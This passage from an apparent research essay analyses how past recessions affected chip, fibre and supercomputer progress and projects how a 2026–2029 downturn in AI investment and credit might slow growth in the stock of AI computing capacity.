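| Sales of chip-making equipment | $47.7 billion | $28.1 billion | −41% |
| Silicon wafer area (square inches) | 5.6 billion | 3.9 billion | −29% |

Chip sales fell mostly because the industry sold less silicon. Wafer area fell by almost the same percentage as sales, so sales per square inch stayed at about $36. Each square inch also held more transistors than the year before. If transistor density rose 41%, the pace of Moore's law, the total number of transistors shipped fell by only about 2%. This estimate is optimistic because factories also made many chips with older processes, but it shows that technical progress can offset a steep fall in physical output within a year.

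The drop also looks worse than it was because 2000 was an exceptional year. Sales in 2001 were only about 7% below those of 1999. The recession was also only one cause of the fall in investment. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) reports that American chip companies' capital expenditure fell from 2001 to 2003 partly because they had just finished several large factories and were outsourcing more of their manufacturing.

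Nordhaus's figures show computing power per dollar growing about 83% a year between the 1990s and the years 2000 to 2006. That was slower than the 110% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s but faster than in any earlier period. These averages cover too many years to show what happened in 2001 itself, but they rule out a long halt in growth.

### The fibre that stayed in the ground

Telecommunications companies crashed harder because they had built for demand that did not exist. In the late 1990s, many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko (2002) found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

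The companies also mistakenly applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, the internet used only a tenth of the capacity of American long-distance networks. Telephone calls and private data lines used the rest and grew much more slowly.

| Use of the network | Demand, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Demand, end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
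| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **399** |

Demand grew about fourfold over four years, which agrees with Odlyzko's estimate. Over the same period, companies laid enough cable to increase the total length of fibre fivefold. New equipment that sends many colours of light through one fibre at once multiplied each fibre's potential capacity by about 100, so total potential capacity grew about 500-fold. By 2002, one fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second, while all traffic on the American internet backbone averaged about 300 gigabits per second.

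Estimates of idle capacity depend on what one counts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put use of the long-distance backbone below 3% in April 2001. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an estimate of 5% to 15% for use of fully equipped internet capacity. It also points out that companies lay spare fibres on purpose, so a high share of unlit fibre does not by itself prove that they wasted money.

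Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reports that the price of a ten-year contract for one type of line fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. A dollar bought 6.7 times as much capacity in 2001, mainly because sellers were desperate. In a glut, price-performance can therefore improve fastest just as investment stops, but only until prices fall to the cost of running the equipment.

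The crash hardly affected internet traffic. Odlyzko estimates that the American internet backbone carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000, 40,000 to 70,000 a year later, and 80,000 to 140,000 in December 2002. His later paper, *Internet Traffic Growth*, found that traffic was still close to doubling every year. At that rate, a network that was 3% to 15% full would take roughly three to five years to fill, so traffic could keep growing for some time without new cables.

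Fibre is an unusually favourable case because a cable can stay in the ground for decades, costs little when idle, and carries more data whenever its owner upgrades the equipment at its ends. Computer chips have none of these advantages. More generally, use can keep growing after investment collapses if the boom has left plenty of spare capacity. If the equipment is already fully used when investment stops, growth has to slow much sooner.

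### Servers and supercomputers in 2008 and 2009

The next recession was longer and affected the whole economy. World chip sales fell by about 9% in 2009. American chip companies' capital expenditure dropped sharply that year, then recovered to $23.7 billion in 2011, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

In *Did the Great Recession Slow Moore's Law?* (2010), Stuart Staniford, who designed data-analysis software, looked for an effect of the recession on the chips themselves. Staniford used the results that manufacturers submit for SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of test programs that here measured how much work a server finished in a given time. For each quarter from the third quarter of 2006, Staniford took the best result for a two-processor server in each of four series, covering Intel and AMD processors on both whole-number and decimal arithmetic.

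Over four years, the best servers became 8.2 to 10.25 times as fast, or roughly 70% to 80% faster each year. Speeds rose in jumps, with plateaus of a few quarters between chip generations. AMD fell well behind Intel and caught up in early 2010. None of the four series slowed visibly during the recession or in the year after it.

The test has one serious limitation, which Staniford mentions but does not pursue. A new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and bring to market, so the newest servers in the data, from the third quarter of 2010, contained chips whose design began between about September 2008 and March 2009. The financial crisis had only just reached its worst at that point. If companies cancelled projects in the spring of 2009, the resulting gap would have appeared after the data ended.

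A later study, *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), covers that gap with a less precise method. It used successive versions of the same tests for processors from 1998 to 2023, and found that the amount of work processors could do at once kept growing at about the same rate until around 2015. Coyle and Hampton allowed the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, so their curve would have smoothed over a slowdown of a year or two, but a lasting slowdown after 2009 should still have lowered it.

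The results also show two slowdowns that recessions don't explain. The speed of a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, when Dennard scaling ended and clock speeds stopped rising. Growth in the amount of work done at once slowed around 2015, during an economic expansion. For ordinary processors, technical limits seem to have mattered more than the business cycle.

Staniford's test does not measure how many of the faster servers customers bought. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, comes closer to measuring purchases. In June 2007, its 500 machines had a combined speed of 4.9 petaFLOP/s (4.9 × 10^15 operations per second).

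| June list | Combined speed (petaFLOP/s) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 11.7 | 2.4× |
| 2009 | 22.6 | 1.9× |
| 2010 | 32.4 | 1.4× |
| 2011 | 58.9 | 1.8× |

Growth fell to its lowest in the year after the recession, when machines ordered during the recession would have arrived, and then partly recovered. We would expect this pattern if buyers delayed their orders while chip designers kept working. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a few giant machines can greatly change the total, and governments pay for many of them.

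Growth at the bottom of the list, where no single machine matters much, slowed for longer. The speed needed to rank 500th grew about 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 but only about 55% a year from then until 2014. A recession that ended in 2009 can't fully explain this. Slower improvement in individual processors probably contributed, and it also gave owners less reason to replace old machines. Tight budgets may have started a habit of keeping computers longer, but the growth figures alone can't separate these causes.

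### Bitcoin miners and falling revenue

Most owners of computers don't switch them off in a recession, but Bitcoin miners switch theirs off when their income falls, because the machines have only one use. Miners earn bitcoins by winning a race of calculations but pay for electricity in ordinary money, so if the price of a bitcoin falls far enough, a machine costs more to run than it earns.

In late 2018, the price of Bitcoin fell from over $6,000 to a little over $3,000 in about a month. The network adjusts the difficulty of its calculations every two weeks or so to match the miners' combined speed. The difficulty fell by about 30% from its October peak to its December low, so miners had withdrawn roughly that share of the network's computing power. By the following summer, the difficulty had passed its October peak.

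In 2022, Bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value, yet mining difficulty rose by over 40%. Miners had ordered large numbers of new machines while prices were high, and manufacturers were still delivering them. Many of the new machines also did more calculations per unit of electricity, so they could cover their running costs at a lower Bitcoin price.

The crashes of 2018 and 2022 show that installed capacity can respond quickly to a fall in revenue, but does not always. An owner who has already paid for a machine gains by running it as long as its income exceeds its running costs, even if it will never earn back its purchase price. In 2018, the income from many old machines fell below their running costs, while in 2022 new machines added more capacity than miners removed by switching machines off.

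### Research budgets over the business cycle

A recession threatens chip companies' research budgets because the companies pay for new designs out of current sales. But in principle it is also a good time for research, because engineers have fewer urgent orders to work on.

The Semiconductor Industry Association says that American chip companies keep their research spending high whatever happens to sales. The association lobbies for government support of chip research, but other figures partly confirm its account. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a table of official US statistics, gives yearly research spending by American makers of chips and other electronic components since 1959. I-Connect007's *Semiconductor R&D Spending to Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* finds that the chip industry's total research spending has fallen in only four years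 since the 1980s.

| Year | US chip and component makers | Chip industry total |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | +16% | −10% |
| 2002 | −9% | −1% |
| 2009 | −6% | −10% |
| 2019 | +15% | −1% |

The two series differ on the timing and size of the cuts in research spending, and even on whether it rose or fell in 2001. They count different companies, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither shows research spending falling nearly as fast as sales. In 2001 the industry's research spending fell by 10% while its sales fell by 32%, so research spending as a share of sales rose by about a third.

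In the FRED figures, American research spending did not pass its 2001 level until 2004, but after 2009 it took only one year to pass its previous peak. The chip industry had a severe recession of its own in 1985 and 1986, when American companies were also losing ground to Japanese ones, but the American companies still increased their research spending by about 20% in each of those years.

Before 2002, spending on chip research fell only in 1975, when it dropped by 8%, and by more after adjusting for inflation. It also fell in 2015, 2017 and 2018, when the American economy was growing. I-Connect007 attributes the weak growth of chip research in those years partly to a wave of mergers. Over six decades, then, recessions and causes within the industry reduced research budgets about equally often.

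Access to credit helps explain why some companies cut research in downturns and others don't. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), followed about 13,000 French companies from 1993 to 2004. Companies that could borrow freely devoted a larger share of their investment to research in bad times. Among companies that had trouble borrowing, the share fell sharply in downturns and rose by less in good times. The effect appeared in industries that rely on outside finance or own few buildings and machines that a lender could seize.

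A recession can have very different effects on two companies that make equally good products. The contrast between chips and telecommunications in 2001 fits this pattern. The Dallas Fed describes telecommunications companies that were left with huge debts and few ways to repay them after investors stopped lending. They could hardly have kept building, whatever they thought of future demand. A large chip maker with cash could keep its engineers, and it had good reason to, because it would lose customers to a competitor if it missed a generation of chips.

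Total spending is also an imperfect measure of useful research. Staniford notes that patent applications clearly drop in bad times, but suspects that managers abandon the least valuable ones first. If they do the same with research projects, a 10% cut in spending slows progress by less than 10%. But a company that lays off a whole design team loses knowledge that it can't quickly replace, even with more money.

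### Short recessions and long design times

The US recession of 2001 lasted eight months, and the one that began in late 2007 lasted 18. Neither lasted longer than it takes to design a chip, so by the time a cancelled project would have produced one, sales were already recovering and companies had money to catch up.

The expected effect was small. Suppose that the pace of chip progress is proportional to research spending, and that chips improve by 41% a year at normal spending. A 10% cut for one year would then set progress back by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, and leave chips 3% worse than they would have been. A change that small could not have been seen in Staniford's series because of their jumps and plateaus.

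The absence of a visible break therefore suggests only that recessions don't do immediate and serious damage to chip progress. It is equally consistent with no damage and with damage in proportion to the cuts in research.

In a longer slump, with research down 30% for five years, the same calculation gives a loss of one and a half years of progress, which would leave chips about 40% worse than on the old trend. No downturn since the invention of the microchip has tested this. The Depression lasted long enough, but computing then depended on mechanical calculators that had been improving slowly for decades.

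## What a downturn would slow today

Three kinds of downturn could slow the growth of computing capacity. In a general recession, most businesses earn less but still want AI. In a collapse of AI investment, companies decide that more capacity won't earn back its cost. In a credit squeeze, lenders and shareholders stop supplying money, even to projects with customers waiting. How much each would slow growth depends on who is paying for the chips in late 2026.

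### Spending beyond cash flow

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with the cash their businesses brought in. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had combined capital expenditure of $556.9 billion, more than their operating cash flow (cash from customers minus running costs) of $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in figures going back to 2011. A year earlier, the same companies had $143.5 billion left over after capital expenditure.

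Epoch AI had predicted that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026, because capital expenditure was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow only 23%. Alphabet and Meta reached that point sooner than Epoch AI's trend lines for them suggested. Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 rather than early 2027, and Meta's did so in the third quarter of 2026, a year earlier than its trend lines suggested.

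The table shows free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and cloud growth from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | no comparable business |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | 48% (Azure) |

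A single quarter's figure can be misleading, and Alphabet's includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a build-up of TPUs for sale. But 王 also cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that six large builders will have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and may not recover until 2029. According to The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, analysts expect the five hyperscalers' yearly capital expenditure to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their cash flow to rise by only about $340 billion.

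The companies have covered the gap by paying shareholders less and raising outside money. Ehsan reports that they cut share buybacks by 83%. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from share sales and $29 billion from debt in the third quarter, after an $85 billion share sale that The Decoder reported earlier. Even Microsoft, which still pays for its data centres from its own cash flow, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

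None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But growth in spending now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

### Promises and borrowed money

The same five companies have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, mostly of data centres, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total equals about four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. It isn't a reliable floor for spending, though, because some leases run for 30 years and some of the money pays for things like content deals. A lease also doesn't necessarily require a company to fill the building with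 new chips.

Developers of AI models depend on outside money more directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans, up to a reported $29 billion.

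Most of the loans with Broadcom's guarantee pay 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without the guarantee pays 8.5%. Part of that difference is because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, since investors lent so much to a company that had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan.

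The arrangement worked in a good market, but the guarantee creates a risk. If Anthropic defaulted in a slump, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders just as its own chip orders fell. That could leave Broadcom with less money to design the next generation of chips.

OpenAI has had the worst recent news. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

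Forlini's source says that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of it is available to spend, it would cover nearly three years of losses at the present rate. But The Next Web reports that the company has committed about $600 billion to computing through 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. That annual figure is twice its current revenue.

### Signs of scarcity

Other evidence suggests that customers still want more computing than they can get. Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and memory makers remain sold out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. 王 reports that Microsoft expects Azure's growth to speed up slightly next quarter, and that customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, 73% more than a year earlier.

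Limits on how much customers can use a model are weaker evidence. In April, Axios linked Anthropic's limits and outages to a lack of servers. But Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same subscription fee. A company might therefore limit heavy users even if it had spare chips.

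OpenAI's flat revenue doesn't contradict the signs of scarcity either. Forlini describes strong competition for business customers, especially from Anthropic, and customers who switch developers still need chips. Two flat months are also too few to show a trend. However, some of the largest cloud customers are AI developers that lose money, which makes the signed contracts less reassuring. If all the money covering OpenAI's $45 billion cash shortfall went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would make up about a tenth of their cloud revenue at the latest quarterly rate. That is an upper limit for OpenAI alone, since it also rents from other companies and has other costs.

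### How each downturn would spread

Companies can cancel chip orders quickly, but they rarely abandon a half-finished building, and a chip design takes years to reach customers. The table gives rough expectations for each kind of downturn, listing the hardware drivers from fastest to slowest to respond, followed by the research drivers that depend on them.

| Driver | Time until the effect shows | Recession, AI demand intact | Collapse of AI investment | Credit squeeze |
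|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip orders | 3–9 months | Small fall, because other buyers are waiting | Steep fall | Steep fall at companies that rely on debt |
| Construction | 1–3 years | Most sites continue | Owners drop early-stage sites | Sites without agreed loans stop |
| Factory expansion | 2–5 years | Some delay | Makers cancel new lines | Fewer customers can pay in advance |
| Chip design | 2 years or more | Little change | Slower progress around 2029 | Little change at companies with cash |
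| Experiment compute | Weeks to 2 years | Slower growth | Smaller budgets but lower rents | Quick cuts at developers short of cash |
| Algorithms | 1–3 years | Little change | Slower progress | Slower progress at those developers |

The delay before a downturn takes effect varies most for experiment compute. A developer with enough money keeps getting the chips it ordered earlier, so its researchers may notice nothing for a year or more. A developer that needs cash can move chips from experiments to paying customers within weeks. OpenAI could move a lot of its capacity this way because about half goes to research and training. This would raise revenue if enough customers used the extra capacity, but it would set back future models.

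#### A general recession

Chips are in short supply, so orders cancelled in a recession would shorten the queue and lower prices before they reduced output. Makers of phones and laptops would also need fewer advanced wafers and less memory. Suppliers could shift some of that production to AI chips, but not all of it quickly, because high-bandwidth memory needs its own packaging.

The greater danger is to the hyperscalers' other income. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which businesses often cut when sales fall. In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers generated operating cash flow at an annual rate of about $724 billion. If it grew 23% in 2027, they would have about $890 billion and would need $210 billion from elsewhere to spend the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect. With no growth, they would need more than $370 billion. A recession could therefore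 force the companies to spend less even if demand for AI held up, because investors might refuse to fund the larger gap.

#### A collapse of AI investment

A collapse would do the most damage because it would affect every driver in turn. Chip orders that companies haven't yet placed would be the cheapest to drop, followed by sites where builders have barely started. Some of these sites are a long way from completion, since Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to take four to five years in all. Memory makers would probably stop expanding before chip companies cut research, because a new production line is useful only if demand returns.

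A downturn in computing investment could also cause a recession. Epoch AI finds that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. If that investment halved, spending would fall by 0.7% of output. The direct loss to the American economy would be smaller, because the country imports many of the chips, but falling share prices would add to the damage.

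#### A credit squeeze

The largest companies could sustain most of today's spending through a credit squeeze. If the five hyperscalers had raised no outside money and used none of their savings in the first nine months of 2026, their operating cash flow would have paid for 97% of their capital expenditure, or 91% after dividends. In 2027, cash flow of $890 billion would pay for about a fifth less capital expenditure than analysts expect, but still somewhat more than in 2026.

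That calculation pools the five companies' finances, but Microsoft's surplus doesn't help Amazon. Without savings or outside money, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would each have had to cut spending. Their combined shortfall in the third quarter was $45 billion, about a fifth of what they and Microsoft spent. The calculation also assumes that cloud customers would keep paying, which is doubtful for those that depend on investors' money.

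Smaller builders would suffer sooner. Lenders to Anthropic's TPU project are releasing their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to release about $24 billion by summer 2027. If they honour the agreement, the project could continue through a downturn. The much larger series of deals planned to follow it would be delayed.

The availability of loans matters more than the interest rate. On a five-year loan for chips with equal yearly payments, a rise from 5.75% to 8.5% increases each payment by only 8%, because most of the payment goes towards the price of the chips. If lenders stop lending, a company without savings can't buy chips at all. Epoch AI's ownership data are somewhat reassuring, because more of the world's AI computing capacity now belongs to companies that could keep buying. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at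 the end of 2025.

### Projecting the stock

The chips already running are the main reason that a fall in spending wouldn't cause an equal fall in capacity. A simple formula gives the size of the stock:

> next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + new additions

Each year's additions equal the previous year's additions multiplied by the growth in spending and the growth in price-performance. At the end of 2025, the stock was 20 million H100e, of which 13 million had been added that year. If price-performance had improved 1.49× in 2026, flat spending would have roughly doubled the stock. If spending had halved instead, additions would have been 13 × 1.49 / 2 = 9.7 million, and the stock would still have grown 1.48×.

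Halved spending gives a surprisingly good result because additions in 2025 made up 65% of the stock, and they need to make up only 33% to keep it growing 1.49× a year. Halving the spending would have reduced additions to almost exactly that share, and improving chips would have kept growth at that rate.

Spending rose sharply in 2026 instead. If additions kept growing at 2.5× a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, companies will have bought about 32 million H100e during the year, bringing the stock to about 52 million. A lull between chip generations may have made the true figure lower than this extrapolation. Growth rates depend on the ratio of additions to stock, so such errors affect them less than they affect the totals. If companies bought 26 million H100e in 2026 instead of 32 million, flat spending in 2027 would make the stock grow 1.84× instead of 1.92×.

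The table starts from the 52 million. Unless otherwise noted, price-performance improves 1.49× a year and no chips are retired. "Halved" means that spending falls by half in 2027 and stays at that level. The analysts' forecast comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which shows $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then almost no growth until 2030.

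| Spending from 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in 2029 | Stock at end of 2029 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7× a year | 2.56× | 2.54× | 2.54× | 860 |
| Follows analysts' forecast | 2.30× | 1.92× | 1.65× | 380 |
| Flat | 1.92× | 1.71× | 1.62× | 277 |
| Flat, chips retire after 3 years | 1.78× | 1.63× | 1.49× | 225 |
| Flat, price-performance stalls | 1.62× | 1.38× | 1.28× | 148 |
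| Halved | 1.46× | 1.47× | 1.48× | 164 |
| Halved, chips retire after 3 years | 1.32× | 1.33× | 1.23× | 112 |
| Halved, price-performance stalls | 1.31× | 1.24× | 1.19× | 100 |
| Halved, with retirement and a stall | 1.17× | 1.05× | 0.75× | 48 |

Halving spending would take the hyperscalers back to about $390 billion, slightly less than they spent in 2025. The stock would still triple in three years if chips kept improving. It would shrink only under the worst combination, and not until 2029, when owners would retire the 32 million H100e they bought in 2026 and replace half of them.

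The assumption that chips last three years is deliberately pessimistic. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years, and if chips lasted that long, retirements would hardly matter before 2030, because companies bought so few chips before 2024. Owners might also keep old chips longer in a slump to avoid buying new ones. But if rental prices fell far enough, they would switch off the oldest chips first, as Bitcoin miners did in 2018. An H100 uses about three times as much power as a Rubin chip for the same number of 8-bit operations.

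A complete stall in price-performance before 2029 is also unlikely, since Rubin and Google's eighth-generation TPUs have already been designed. A slump could improve price-performance at first by reducing Nvidia's profit margin. If spending halved and chip prices fell 30%, buyers would get 71% as much new capacity as with flat spending, and the stock of computing capacity would grow 1.66× in 2027. A stall is more of a concern for the 2030s, when chip companies would have had several years of smaller research budgets.

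The analysts' forecast may be the most useful row because it involves no crash. If spending just levels off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion, growth in the stock would slow from about 2.6× in 2026 to 1.65× in 2029. Analysts have underestimated spending before, though. The Next Web reports that they raised their 2026 forecast from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

### Flat funding and the largest training runs

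Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument about single training runs in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, to the one then planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast overall, which is growth of 3.55× a year. Part of that growth comes from better chips, but the cost of a leading system was also rising about 2.35× a year, to $22–28 billion at Abilene.

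At that pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once the budget stops growing, only better price-performance can make the system larger, so growth falls from 3.55× to about 1.4× a year.

From 2022 to 2028, leading training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast. Another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years at 1.4× a year, until about 2050, or 19 years at Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49×.

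Nesov also expects text to run short at about the same time. A mixture-of-experts model trained with the 5×10^28 FLOP of a 2028 system might ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests developers could train on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but in experiments, repeated text has lost much of its value after about five passes. Unless developers find other kinds of data or better methods, the last part of the growth in compute would therefore improve models less than earlier growth did.

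The $140 billion system looks more affordable now that Amazon alone plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026. The $770 billion system still looks unaffordable, since it would cost as much as all the hyperscalers together are investing this year.

Several commenters accepted the general argument but questioned the 1.4× figure. One expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which could make a data centre 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because the saving can happen only once.

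Another commenter counted chips instead of dollars. They expected arithmetic speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.35× a year over the next few years, production of AI chips 1.65× and the share of chips used in one run 1.5×, or about 3.3× combined. After a slowdown in investment, chip production might still grow 1.3× a year and speed per area 1.2×, or 1.56× combined. The difference between 1.56× and 1.4× a year matters over decades. At 1.56×, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years.

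Growth in spending can reconcile the two estimates. If spending grows 10% a year instead of staying flat, and price-performance grows 1.4×, together they give 1.54×. Some growth in spending seems more likely than none over twenty years, since the economy grows too and more people would learn to use the models. But price-performance could slow down if flat chip sales held back chip research.

The commenter who expected lower profit margins also expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would become obviously slower only in about 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and researchers can keep finding better methods with the chips they have. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both chips and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The simple model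 of research gives about 11 months when experiment compute has been tripling every year. The commenter's guess is longer because it allows for companies using their existing staff and chips better once they no longer have to absorb so many new ones. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Growth in the world's total computing capacity would also slow more gradually than Nesov estimates for a single system. Nesov compares systems that a developer buys new about every two years, so each reflects only recent spending. The world's total includes several years of purchases and keeps growing faster than price-performance while large recent additions accumulate. A developer could soften the slowdown by training on old and new chips together, although mixed systems are harder to use fully.

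### Falling share prices

A fall in share prices doesn't have to reduce investment. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in an essay that AI shares could crash even while the technology kept improving. Investors had priced in such fast growth that AI revenue might disappoint them if it failed to double in a year. A crash would slow AI somewhat by making it harder for companies to raise money.

One reader thought Todd understated the effect, arguing that AI depends unusually heavily on investment because its progress comes from exponential growth in chips and researchers. Apple, by comparison, held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so less money would hardly have harmed the iPhone.

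Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in computing investment would slow AI progress a lot, but gave two reasons why a crash might not cause one. Hyperscalers earn steady income from their older businesses, so they can keep building when their share prices fall. Past spending has also already secured a good deal of growth, and a cut might take a couple of years to have its full effect, by which time new advances could have brought investors back. The reader was convinced and became less worried that lower investment and weaker AI progress would reinforce each other.

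Todd has since become less sure of the point about steady income, because companies now fund more of their investment with debt and invest a much larger share of their revenue. The 2026 cash-flow figures support this doubt. Hyperscalers that spend more than they earn need either willing lenders or a share price high enough to make selling shares worthwhile.

Share prices and investment moved separately in October 2026. AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*), and later that month Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day. Yet Fitzgerald's tally of planned 2026 spending at the four largest companies barely changed, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion at the end of October. Only Microsoft cut its plan, because of late deliveries. This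 is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crash, because the year was nearly over, so most of the money was already spent, and share prices had fallen by far less than half. Plans for 2027 will be a better test, but Meta has so far declined to give a figure.

Chips on order and buildings near completion could raise capacity through most of 2027 even if spending stopped growing immediately. But buildings planned for 2029 might not add capacity, because their owners can still leave them unfinished or empty.

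### Cheap chips after a crash

A glut would make computing cheap. Nesov puts the full cost of a Blackwell chip, with its share of the servers and network, at about $55,000. Spread over five years, that is $1.26 an hour. The electricity for a chip and its cooling costs only about 15 cents an hour, at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with upkeep added, rents could fall by more than three-quarters before owners had reason to switch off many chips.

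Researchers with money would gain from this. A university or start-up could run experiments it could not have afforded during the boom, and many useful inventions have needed fairly little compute.

The benefit would be much smaller for the leading developers. If a developer's research budget and chip rents both fall by half, its researchers have the same amount of compute as before. A developer that has signed a five-year lease at boom prices, as Anthropic has, doesn't get the lower rent unless it can renegotiate. A company that owns its chips has the same number after a crash as before.

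Low rents would also discourage anyone from buying new chips, which would eventually end the glut. Telephone companies could use their surplus fibre for decades, but chips bought in 2026 may be worth running for only about five years, or less if newer chips use much less power. A crash could leave researchers with plenty of computing for two or three years and too little afterwards, when the old chips wear out and memory makers haven't built the factories needed to supply their replacements.
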